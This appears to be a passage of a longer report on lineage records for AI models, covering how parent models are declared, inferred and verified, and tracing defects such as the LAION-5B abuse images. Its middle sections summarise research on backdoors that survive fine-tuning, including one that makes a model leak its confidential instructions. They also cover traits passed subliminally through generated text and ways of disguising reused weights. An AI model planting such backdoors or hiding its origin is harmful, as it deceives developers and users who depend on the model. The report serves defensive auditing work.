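Some links surprise even the developers. The Olmo team avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of their licence, but its fine-tuning data includes some questions that Llama 3.1 had rewritten for a dataset called Big-Math. Olmo got those questions through another dataset, OpenThoughts3, which had taken them from Big-Math. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained Claude 4 on web text written by Claude 3. A record made at the time could not have listed that link, because nobody knew about it.

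### What publishers declare

Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's parent in a tag, but it doesn't require the tag or check it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted the tags on 1,922,385 models. Only 29.6% had a tag for a base model, and 7.1% had one for a training dataset. The first figure overstates the problem a little, because a model trained from scratch has no parent. The second is far below the 39% that Erfan and colleagues found in their generated AIBOMs, probably because their sample left out models with 100 downloads or fewer.

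The description on a model's page can sometimes fill the gap. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 cases with a known parent, ignoring the tags and looking for model names in the text. The correct parent appeared in 54.3% of cases. The share could be lower for models with no tag, since they may well have worse descriptions.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest study of these family trees, with data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models. One of its examples is the family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 147 models over five generations. IBM's model had 18 children, of which 13 were quantised copies. Only two of the 18 had children of their own, so most of the family descends through those two. If the record for either one had omitted its parent, a whole branch would have lost its recorded link to IBM.

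Documentation shrinks as models pass from one developer to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's description was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of the derived models' descriptions contained wording that marks automatically generated text. A short description is fine if it names the parent and links to the parent's longer description. The licence also changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, often to a more permissive one. Some of these changes may breach the parent's terms, and a buyer who sees only the child's licence would not notice.

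### Filling the gaps with SemFin

Even when a publisher names the parent, the record often omits how the new model was made. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) describes SemFin, a tool meant to predict the method, such as fine-tuning or merging. SemFin uses the publisher's tags and which settings are present in the configuration file, a short list that the software needs to load a model. Quantised models, for example, usually have settings for the number of bits per weight. SemFin can also predict a missing licence.

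SemFin does not identify a model's parent, so the researchers used the name given in the configuration file or on the model's page. They found an entry for 93% of the models, but many were useless, such as `/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x`, a temporary folder on somebody's computer. The software often fills in this entry automatically with the location it loaded the parent from, much as a package manager writes a lock file, but nothing breaks if that location no longer exists.

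The researchers started with 1,048,575 Hugging Face models from January 2025. An Excel sheet holds exactly that many rows below its header, so the collection may have been cut short. They kept the 317,133 language models that had a task label and a configuration file. For 47% of these, they identified the method from keywords such as "merged" or "4bit" in the files, tags and names, and they used SemFin to predict it for the rest. On 16,579 models held back for testing, SemFin was right about 83% of the time for the method and 74% for the licence.

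SemFin's answer was counted as right if it agreed with the keywords. The researchers looked through 384 models by hand to find more keywords, not to check whether the labels were true. If a publisher calls a distilled model "fine-tuned", SemFin is marked wrong for correctly labelling it "distilled".

The researchers then recorded the sequence of methods in each line of descent, such as fine-tuning followed by merging, counting repeated steps of the same kind as one. The declared information produced 76 different sequences. Adding SemFin's predictions raised the total to 155, including 86 that did not appear in the declared information. Some of the 86 are probably errors. At 83% accuracy, SemFin would label all three steps of a three-step sequence correctly only about 57% of the time, and one wrong label can create a sequence that never happened. The predictions also raised the number of models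 in lines that consist only of pruning (removing parts of a model) from 91 to 3,493, a 38-fold increase, compared with about six-fold for fine-tuning. SemFin may be predicting rare methods too often.

Repeated cycles of fine-tuning and merging are rare in the data from Ajibode and colleagues, although they call such cycles a "dominant pattern". After the predictions, 89% of the lines of descent used only one kind of method, and fine-tuning followed by merging made up 1.1%. Some long alternating sequences exist, including one with seven steps, but the study may undercount them because it kept only the most downloaded parent of each merged model. In the example, it would have dropped either Alder-Claims or Cedar-Legal from the history of Cedar-Desk. A format for lineage records should therefore allow several parents and any number of steps, even if most records need only one of each.

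### Inferring the parent from weights or outputs

If nobody has named the parent model, an outsider can try to identify it from the model itself. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, samples weights from the same positions in two models and measures how closely they agree. It also compares how widely the weights vary from layer to layer, a pattern that survives heavier retraining. For a typical 15-gigabyte model, it reads only 100 to 300 megabytes.

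In the main test, the tool picked the correct parent for all 13 models from a list of eight candidates, and reported no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. These are good results, but the test was small enough that the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%. Even a rate of 1% would be a problem in practice. The tool has 37 reference models, and if errors were independent, checking one model against all of them would produce at least one false match 31% of the time.

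The test also excluded two difficult models. One was SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool reported no match because it can't yet compare models with different numbers of layers. A "no match" result is therefore weak evidence that a developer started from scratch.

The same samples can reveal the recipe of a merge. Suppose that a weight is 0.20 in one parent, 0.30 in the other and 0.24 in the merged model. If *a* is the first parent's share, then

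*0.24 = a × 0.20 + (1 − a) × 0.30*

and *a* is 0.6, or 60%. The tool finds the shares that best fit about half a million such positions. For Monarch-7B, a merge whose author had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. But someone has to supply the list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent off the list for another model, the tool gave 44% of the credit to a grandparent.

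Other methods need only a model's outputs. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) changes the model's input in set ways and compares how the probabilities of its possible outputs shift. It ranked the documented parent first for all 22 models tested, across 411 comparisons. The true parent was always among the candidates, which makes the task easier than deciding whether any of them is the parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* tries to rebuild whole family trees, but it tests its method on five small trees made for the study, using only adapters for the fine-tuning. Neither result is much evidence of how well such methods would work on a commercial model whose developer is trying to hide its origin.

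Black Duck's auditors do a similar task when they look for libraries in a compiled program, and both methods can recognise only what is in their reference collection. Libraries in a program stay more or less separate, so an auditor can find 100 of them one by one. Fine-tuning spreads its changes across the parent's weights, so the tool has to compare whole models.

Both methods also fail when someone copies only the behaviour, by rewriting a library in new code or by distilling a model. Someone who reuses a model's weights can disguise them by reordering them without changing the model's behaviour. One of modelDNA's measures is designed to recognise reordered weights, but Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that have defeated methods once thought robust.

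An accusation that one model was derived from another can remain unresolved even when the weights are public. In July 2025, an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The two models scored 0.927 on a similarity measure on which unrelated pairs usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, the analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat the test. Outsiders cannot compare the weights of closed models, and many hosted services return only text, which rules out methods that need the model's output probabilities.

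### Cursor's Composer 2

A leaked name revealed the base model of one widely used commercial product. Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. According to Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*, the announcement mentioned "continued pretraining" and reinforcement learning but did not name the base model. Within a day, a developer examining Cursor's network traffic noticed that requests went to a model called `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Kimi K2.5 is an open model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company.

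Moonshot confirmed the connection on 20 March. Its statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a hosting company. So the problem was late disclosure rather than unlicensed use. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor's Lee Robinson also confirmed the connection and said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes this as a quarter of the pretraining, which is not quite the same. Co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and promised to be clearer about future models, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

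Cursor's own systems already recorded the correct base model, because they needed a precise name to send each request to the right model. The component lists in SBOMs are likewise most accurate when the software can't work without them. The internal name also includes the training method and what looks like a date, 17 March. Cursor could have put "derived from Kimi K2.5 by further pretraining and reinforcement learning" in its announcement with almost no effort.

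The omission lasted only a day or two, but it could have lasted much longer if Cursor had chosen a different internal name. A customer whose policy ruled out models from certain countries or suppliers would have had no way to apply that policy. Robinson's point that most of the computing was Cursor's own is relevant to how much credit Cursor deserves, but the base still needs to be named, since someone investigating a defect in Kimi K2.5 would want to test Composer 2 as well.

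Later disclosures were better. Cursor published a paper that names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reported that the new model came from the same version of Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2. However, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the extra training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed, so that data is still a known unknown.

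### When a modifier becomes a provider under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its documentation duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. The Act gives no number for how much modification this takes, but the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest one. A modifier generally becomes the provider of the modified model if

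*computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original*

Under the guidelines, a modifier that doesn't know the second figure and can't estimate it uses 10²³ operations instead, or 10²⁵ if the original is one of the very capable models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. For models outside that group, the new provider's duties cover only its own modification.

According to Robinson, Cursor used about three times as much computing as went into the base model, or about nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor would be its provider and would have to publish a summary of its training data.

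Fine-tuning Brook would take far less than a third of the compute used to train Alder. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If Brook's 50,000 questions and answers average 500 tokens and it trains on them three times, that is 75 million tokens. If Alder trained on 6 trillion tokens, as Olmo 3 did, Brook's share is about 0.001%, and reaching a third would take 2 trillion tokens.

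The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether a lineage record is needed, although sparing small companies paperwork is reasonable. Brook's 75 million tokens could include personal data or planted examples. Merging needs almost no training, so Cedar could combine two companies' models without becoming a provider, however much the result differed from both. If five companies modified a model in turn and each added a fifth of the original computing, they would double the total, but none would cross the one-third threshold. That threshold is indicative under the guidelines, so the Commission has some room to treat such cases differently.

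### Models that change after release

A record can name the right parent and still point to the wrong model if the parent has since changed. On Hugging Face, a publisher can replace the files in a model's repository without changing its name. Suppose Brook downloads Alder-Base in March and Alder uploads a retrained version in May. Brook's record still lists "Alder-Base", but anyone who follows the link in June will find a model that Brook never used. They might test it for a defect, find nothing and wrongly conclude that Alder-Claims is safe.

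Brook can fix this with little effort by recording the identifier that Hugging Face gives each saved state of a repository, along with a hash of the weights. The usual base-model tag contains only the repository's name, so ideally fine-tuning software would add the identifier automatically. The identifier is no help if the publisher deletes the repository, but if Brook has kept a copy of the weights, it can still use the hash to prove which model it used. Hong and colleagues found six ancestors of Olmo 3 whose documentation was missing or no longer existed.

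Hosted models are harder to identify exactly because the customer never has the weights, and a provider can update a model without changing its name. If Brook had used a hosted model to draft some of the answers in Claims-QA, it would need to record the dates of use as well as the model's name. The record would be more precise if Brook had used a dated version, which some providers offer and promise not to change. Otherwise, Brook would have to rely on the provider to know, perhaps years later, which weights it was serving on a given day.

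In one respect, a lineage record should stay accurate longer than an SBOM. "Brook fine-tuned Alder-Claims from this exact version of Alder-Base in March" describes a past event, so it stays true whatever Alder does next. It needs a correction only if Brook learns something new about its sources, as Anthropic did with Claude 4.

The exception is a link that stays active. If Brook's chatbot sends each reply to another company's hosted model to check for offensive content, the system changes whenever that company updates its model, even if Brook changes nothing. Hong and colleagues mark such links as "dynamic" to distinguish them from one-time events like fine-tuning. For a dynamic link, Brook would need to log which version of the checking model handled each reply, if the other company reveals it.

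## Tracing a defect from a dataset or model to its descendants

With a complete lineage record, an investigator could list every descendant of a defective dataset or model within minutes of the defect being announced. The list would show where the defect might be, as an SBOM does for a flawed library, but not which descendants have it. It also might not prompt anyone to act. In the best-known case so far, the main model's developers had published its lineage, but the model stayed on its main download site for eight months.

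### The LAION-5B case

LAION-5B is an index of about 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the public web. The nonprofit LAION built it for research, and developers used parts of it to train image generators. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search of the index that found many hundreds of images of child sexual abuse, partly by comparing image hashes with those of known abuse images. 404 Media reported a total of 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

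LAION took down the dataset and every derived dataset it could reach on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out, and urged users to delete or clean their copies. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the finding from the press, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. Researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the maintainers privately so that a fix is ready when they publish.

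In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset. It had compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from British and Canadian child-protection organisations, plus Thiel's list, and removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million. The release didn't change existing copies. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that an open dataset is hard to clean when no central body hosts the data. LAION let users compare their copies with the new version and delete whatever was missing from it. The missing entries include tens of millions of harmless ones, so the comparison doesn't reveal which links are illegal.

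Outsiders could identify only the models whose developers had named their data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that the developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. The paper seems to be wrong about Imagen, because Google's description of the model refers to LAION-400M, an older and smaller dataset.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an unusually good lineage record. Its card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, traces the model back through version 1.2 to version 1.1 and names the part of LAION-5B used at each stage. The card for Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024, mentions only "a wide variety of data", including synthetic and filtered public data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) suggests that increased scrutiny may explain the secrecy. If so, other developers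 became less open because they saw that those who disclosed the most attracted the most criticism.

According to Fortune (2023), the remedies proposed at the time included withdrawing the older version of Stable Diffusion. But Runway ML, which had released version 1.5, left it on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports more than 6 million downloads in the month before its removal. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Another site, Civitai, kept the model and hundreds of its derivatives online. Its spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that the company did not know what data the model had used, although the model card listed it.

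So locating the main model took almost no time, and the delay came from deciding what to do and making the repairs. Lineage records would have helped more with finding the derivatives. In *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, companies said that one of their main obstacles was not knowing which models were affected. The study also mentions a lack of financial incentive to remove popular models, which lineage records would not change.

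### Which models saw the images?

Many developers used only part of LAION-5B, so IEEE Spectrum goes too far when it says that every model trained on the dataset was trained on abuse images.

According to the card, the first stage of Stable Diffusion 1.1 ran for 237,000 steps of 2,048 images each. That is about 485 million images, or at most a quarter of the 2 billion in the English-language part of LAION-5B. Thiel's hashes matched 788 entries in that part. If the training program drew images at random and the links still worked, the model would have been trained on nearly 200 of them, so it was almost certainly trained on some.

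PLIP, a model for analysing medical images, is a very different case. Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, report that its developers used 32,000 images from LAION-5B. For a random sample of that size, the expected number of abuse images is

*32,000 × 2,236 ÷ 5.8 billion ≈ 0.012*

or about a 1% chance of including even one. The true chance is presumably lower, since PLIP's developers wanted pathology images. The researchers say, correctly, that such images "may have" been in the training data.

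They also found four healthcare models that rely on PLIP. Each took at least two hours to check, and the whole search took more than 60 hours, because they had to read papers and model cards in many formats. At two hours each, checking 1,000 descendants would take one person about a year, while a program could search machine-readable records in seconds. But if the records gave only the dataset's name, the search would flag both Stable Diffusion and PLIP. To tell them apart, the records would need to include at least the subset and its size, and they would have to list individual images for anyone to be certain.

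### Which defects descendants inherit

| Defect | Do descendants inherit it? | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe model file, which runs an attacker's code when opened | Exact copies do; fine-tuned models normally don't | Scan the file or compare its hash |
| Unlawful training data | Certainly, as part of their history; only sometimes in what they can produce | Check the data record, then test the model |
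| Licence conflict | Certainly, if the terms cover derived models | Read the licences |
| Tampered training data | Sometimes | Test each model |
| Unwanted behaviour | Unpredictably | Test each model |

Some model file formats can hold code as well as weights, so a model file can carry malicious code. A developer who fine-tunes a model from such a file normally saves the new weights in a new file, without the malicious code. The lineage record is still useful because it shows who opened the original file and may have had their machines compromised.

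The lineage record can be enough by itself to reveal licence conflicts. Ajibode and colleagues found that 34.8% of the licence patterns in declared lines of descent were incompatible, and the figure rose only to 36.8% after SemFin filled in missing licences. The most common problem was a commercial licence on a model whose parent had a non-commercial one. Conflicts with dataset terms are harder to establish because lawyers disagree about whether those terms bind models trained on the data. The terms can also change later. PLIP's developers trained it on Twitter posts, and the platform has since changed its rules on data use.

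### Planted behaviour after fine-tuning

An attacker who tampers with training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. Recent experiments suggest that fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove it.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model reveal its confidential instructions. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the backdoor.

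Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on how the developer fine-tunes. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested this on a small model, using programming and mathematics problems. After ordinary fine-tuning that updated all the weights, the backdoor worked 67% of the time. After fine-tuning with steps to preserve the model's earlier skills, which developers have good reasons to preserve, it worked 100% of the time.

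Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that backdoors in models that developers adapt into programming assistants could survive both fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. An attacker could also prepare a model in advance to make survival more likely. Because researchers designed these backdoors, some of them specifically to last, the results are poor estimates for accidentally contaminated data. But they do mean that developers shouldn't rule out a suspect model just because they fine-tuned it themselves.

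### Traits passed through generated text

A model can also pick up a trait from another model's output when the output contains no visible trace of it, an effect called subliminal learning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, fine-tuned "teacher" models to favour a particular animal and had them write sequences of numbers. They trained "student" models on the numbers and measured how likely each student was to name the animal. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. These are the results for the Pythia models, most of which have only 160 million weights:

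| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

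Chance alone would rarely produce more than about 4%, so even the 14% is unlikely to be luck. But the preference passed much more often and much more strongly between copies of the same model. An investigator therefore needs a record of which model wrote the training text and whether it shares a base with the model trained on that text.

The training method can matter as much. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher instructed to love cats. A student with all its weights fine-tuned named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with a very small adapter. Both students had the same parent and data, so a record that omitted the method would not distinguish them. More number sequences also strengthened the effect.

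A fondness for cats is harmless, and neither result shows that a dangerous trait would pass as easily. If one did, lineage could be the only clue, because someone inspecting the training data would find only numbers.

### If 1,000 models descend from a defective one

Suppose a defective base model has 1,000 descendants. 40% of them declare the link and 30% inherit the defect, and the two are independent.

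| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link declared | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Link not declared | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

A search of the records flags 400 models, of which 120 are affected and 280 (70%) are false alarms. It misses 180 of the 300 affected models. The assumed 40% is a little high, since fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face have a listed base model.

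Better records would fix only the misses. If every descendant declared the link, the search would find all 300 affected models but also flag the other 700, so 70% of the matches would still be false. The 92.0% false-alarm rate for software scanners has a similar cause. Reducing the false alarms requires a test. Suppose a test catches 90% of affected models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Applied to the 400, it would flag 122 models, 108 of them affected, and miss 12 affected models.

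The assumption of independence is probably optimistic, because anyone who deliberately spreads a defective model has a reason to hide its parent. If 20% of the declared descendants and about 37% of the undeclared ones were affected, the total number affected would still be 300, but the search would find only 80.

Descendants become harder to trace with each generation. If models name only their immediate parent, and only 40% do so, a search can reach 16% of grandchildren and 6.4% of great-grandchildren. Comparing weights could restore some of the missing links, but only where the weights are available.

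### Registries of defects

SBOM scanners rely on shared databases of vulnerabilities, but lineage records have nothing comparable. Friedman and Leiserson suggest requiring suppliers to follow new information about risks and work out whether it affects them, but suppliers would currently have to collect much of it from research papers and the news.

The CVE programme does cover some AI flaws, because the software that runs a model is a product like any other. For example, a flaw in PyTorch, a library for training and running models, let a malicious model file run code (CVE-2025-32434). A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, could expose a user's data to an attacker (CVE-2025-32711).

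Defects in datasets and weights fit the CVE system less well. The illegal links in LAION-5B didn't help anyone break into a computer. A backdoor in a base model is closer to an ordinary vulnerability, but a CVE record normally lists the affected versions of a product. Nobody can list all the descendants of a popular model while people keep making new ones.

The AI Incident Database gathers news reports of harm involving AI. It lists the LAION-5B case as incident 624, with 18 reports, but a scanner cannot match news articles to a model's hash. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues methods of attack rather than affected models. The AI Vulnerability Database, a community project, suits lineage records better because it covers problems in particular models and datasets, but developers are not required to report to it.

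The best working example of tracing defects may be the lists of image hashes that child-protection organisations keep. The lists identify each illegal image exactly, a program can match the hashes in bulk, and approved organisations can use them without seeing or publishing the images. However, these images are unusually easy to catalogue, because the law defines what is illegal and an exact copy always has the same hash. Planted instructions and unwanted behaviour are harder to catalogue, because a planted instruction can take thousands of forms and developers don't agree on what counts as unwanted behaviour.

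Wang and colleagues propose a shared index of model records that would automatically warn the owners of descendants when someone reports a problem upstream. The index held just over 50 records in 2024, while Hugging Face alone now has millions of models. An entry in a full registry would need the exact version or hash of the defective dataset or model and a test that developers could run on their own models. It should also state which kinds of fine-tuning are known to preserve the defect. Somebody would have to pay analysts to maintain the registry, and the backlog in the National Vulnerability Database shows how difficult that is even for software.

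### Repairing or withdrawing a model

Developers can replace a flawed library, but they may have to retrain a flawed model and its descendants. If Alder retrained Alder-Base, Brook would have to redo its fine-tuning and Cedar would have to redo its merge.

Retraining may also fail to remove the behaviour that prompted it. Thorn warns that an image generator may still be able to produce abuse images after its developers remove all such images from the training data, by combining other things it has learned. And releasing a better model does not take the old one out of circulation. Stability AI, which had funded the training of Stable Diffusion 1.5, says it filtered the data for later versions, but Thorn found that offenders still preferred models based on version 1.5.

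Filtering the data before training avoids this work. Amazon removed 1,098,047 suspected abuse images and videos from its training data in 2025. Its staff later reviewed them and found that 4,376 were real and the other 99.60% were false alarms. Losing the false alarms hardly affected the model, because a developer with billions of items can spare a million. They caused more trouble for the US centre that collects such reports, which received all of them before Amazon retracted the false ones. Child-safety officials also complained that Amazon had not said where the material came from, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). Amazon has since supplied web addresses for the confirmed items, which it could have done from the start with a record of each item's source.

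Developers can also filter a finished model's output. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with a safety checker that compares each image with a list of forbidden concepts. This can work well on a hosted service, where the provider controls the software, but people who download a model can run it without the checker.

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. It would take far less compute than retraining, but the developer has to show that it worked. This is particularly hard to show for a backdoor, because a model can pass every ordinary test while the hidden behaviour remains.

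Withdrawal is the fastest remedy, but its effect is limited once people have copies. Users have re-uploaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Hugging Face since Runway removed it. After Civitai banned models that generate images of real people without their consent, users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, 404 Media found. Many had generic names that hid their purpose. Hosts could block exact copies under any name by checking uploads against the hashes of withdrawn files, but altered copies would get through. Thorn recommends that hosts also remove the derivatives of models trained on abuse images until their developers have rebuilt them without those images. To do that, hosts would need to know which models are derivatives.

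Brook is in a better position than the hosts because it controls the only deployed copy of its chatbot. If researchers found a backdoor in Alder-Base, Brook could switch off Alder-Claims the same day, test it and then decide whether to rebuild it on another base model. The only lineage information Brook would need is the exact version of Alder-Base it had used.

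## Enforcing a lineage requirement

Brook's customers and regulators did not observe the training, so they have to decide whether to believe Brook's record of which version of Alder-Base it used. Four kinds of evidence could help them.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | Brook has committed itself to a statement | Whether the statement is true |
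| Signed record | Someone with Brook's key issued the record, and nobody has altered it since | Whether the record is complete or true |
| Record captured during training | Files with these hashes went into the run and this model came out, provided the platform worked properly | What the files contain and where they came from |
| Outside audit | The things the auditor examined matched the record at the time | Everything the auditor did not examine |

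A self-attestation, in which a company vouches for its own record, is useful mainly because lying in it has consequences. Friedman and Leiserson point to contract law and the law on false claims as sources of those consequences, but only if the requirement is clear enough. A supplier can easily break a promise to "list every parent model", and that breach is much easier to prove than a failure to "keep adequate records".

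The software attestations under M-22-18 received little checking. In January 2025 President Biden ordered CISA to develop a central way to verify that suppliers' forms were complete, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*. President Trump removed that instruction in June, seven months before OMB dropped the attestation requirement. The planned check would have covered only whether the forms were complete, which is much easier to establish than whether they were truthful.

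A digital signature can reveal tampering with a record, but it does not show that the record is complete. Brook's software computes a hash of the record and combines it with a private key that only Brook holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that Brook's key produced the signature and that the record has not changed since. If Brook left Claims-QA out of the record before signing, the signature would still verify. Signing does protect Brook and its customers from tampering by others. Radanliev and colleagues warn that attackers could replace an unsigned list with a fake one, or add a malicious dependency to it, without anyone noticing.

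### AIBoMGen

A record is harder to falsify if someone other than the developer makes it. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a prototype platform that trains a model for a developer and documents the training as it happens. Suppose Brook wants a small model that estimates repair costs from photos of damaged cars. The process would run as follows:

1. Brook uploads a starting model, the photos and the training settings. It cannot log in to the machine or run its own code there.
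2. A scheduler passes the job to a worker program in an isolated container.
3. The worker downloads the files, trains the model, and notes the software environment and computing resources.
4. It hashes the inputs and outputs, including the photos, the starting model, the finished model and the logs.
5. It puts the hashes into an attestation and signs it. It then generates an AIBOM in the CycloneDX format that refers to the attestation, and signs that too.
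6. It stores the results. A customer can submit the AIBOM to the platform to check the signatures, or submit a model file to check that its hash matches.

Brook never writes the record, so it can't leave out a file that it uploaded. But this design limits what Brook can train. The prototype supports only classification (sorting items into categories) and regression (predicting numbers) on tables and images, using one software library, so Brook could not have trained Alder-Claims on it.

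Vandendriessche and colleagues measured how long it took to produce the record on a single computer with a consumer graphics card. It took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Its share of the total time fell from 2.9% in the shortest runs to 0.2% in the longest. The files describing the training were also tiny compared with the models.

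The timing test varied only the number of passes through the data, which doesn't change how much data there is to hash. A large dataset would take longer to hash, but probably not long enough to matter. Hashing the Olmo 3 training mix would take roughly 0.5% of the time it took to produce the larger Olmo 3 model.

The paper also reports that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to files. This is plausible, given how hashes work, but the security evaluation is mostly reasoning about possible attacks and includes no detection rates. The attacks left unaddressed are more serious. Someone who broke out of the container could interfere with the training or the record. The prototype also signs everything with one key, so anyone who stole it could forge a record for any model.

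The platform cannot detect some other problems. It checks that a dataset has the right structure, but a poisoned dataset can pass that check. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that AIBOMs could include "verifiable" fields for licensing and consent. The platform could verify that Brook had stated a licence, but not that the photographers had agreed to it.

The starting model is the biggest gap for lineage. Brook could train a model on unlawfully obtained photos elsewhere, upload the result as its starting model, and run one short round of training on lawfully obtained ones. The signed record would be accurate but would omit the unlawful photos. To close this gap, the platform would also have to require a trustworthy record for the starting model. The researchers list automatically linking records into a full chain as future work.

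A neutral platform also needs an operator, and the researchers suggest cloud infrastructure backed by a government consumer protection agency. A small company might accept that, but Alder would have to hand over its entire training mix, which it regards as a trade secret, and find an agency with thousands of high-end processors. If Alder ran the platform itself, the record would still be more accurate than a handwritten one, but it would no longer be independent evidence.

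### TAIBOM and hardware-based records

*TAIBOM*, by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, instead addresses the case where different organisations own the data, train the model and deploy it. In its framework, each dataset, piece of code, configuration and set of weights has a signed, versioned description with a hash and links to the things it came from. Alder could sign the descriptions of Crawl-24 and Alder-Base, and Brook those of Claims-QA and Alder-Claims. A customer could then follow the links from Alder-Claims back to Crawl-24, which the AIBoMGen prototype does not yet allow. The framework also links each model to the SBOM of the code that trained it, so anyone who learned of a new flaw in a training library could find the affected models.

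TAIBOM therefore covers more of the lineage than AIBoMGen, but with weaker evidence at each step, because it doesn't require a neutral platform to monitor the training. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" doesn't mean secure and that the framework assumes honest dataset providers and signers. They also list data poisoning among the problems TAIBOM can detect, but it can detect only tampering that happens after the data is signed. If someone planted pages in Crawl-24 before Alder signed it, every check would still pass.

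They leave two practical problems open. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, someone has to withdraw the signed statements about it and everything built from it, but the framework has no procedure for this yet. The second problem is very large datasets, for which they suggest signing hashes of a sample. Sampling detects widespread corruption well but would probably miss a careful attacker's small changes. If Alder signed a random 1% of the blocks in Crawl-24 and someone later changed ten blocks, the signed sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Hashing every page would avoid this, and the Olmo 3 estimate suggests that it would be practical for developers.

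Vandendriessche and colleagues describe Atlas, a hardware-based system designed to provide independent evidence without requiring the developer to hand over its data. It uses a feature of Intel processors that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Atlas logs the steps of training and use in a ledger that nobody can edit afterwards, and produces attestations for the model's users. In principle, Alder could train on its own machines and still give Brook evidence that doesn't depend on Alder's word.

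Brook would then have to trust the hardware instead. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that such systems need particular equipment, which adds cost and ties users to a supplier. They add that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract information from protected areas of Intel's processors. Atlas also doesn't use a standard AIBOM format. The hardware can prove that a program read a certain file but, like the other two systems, it can't prove that the file was lawful or free of planted text.

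### Checking a record from outside

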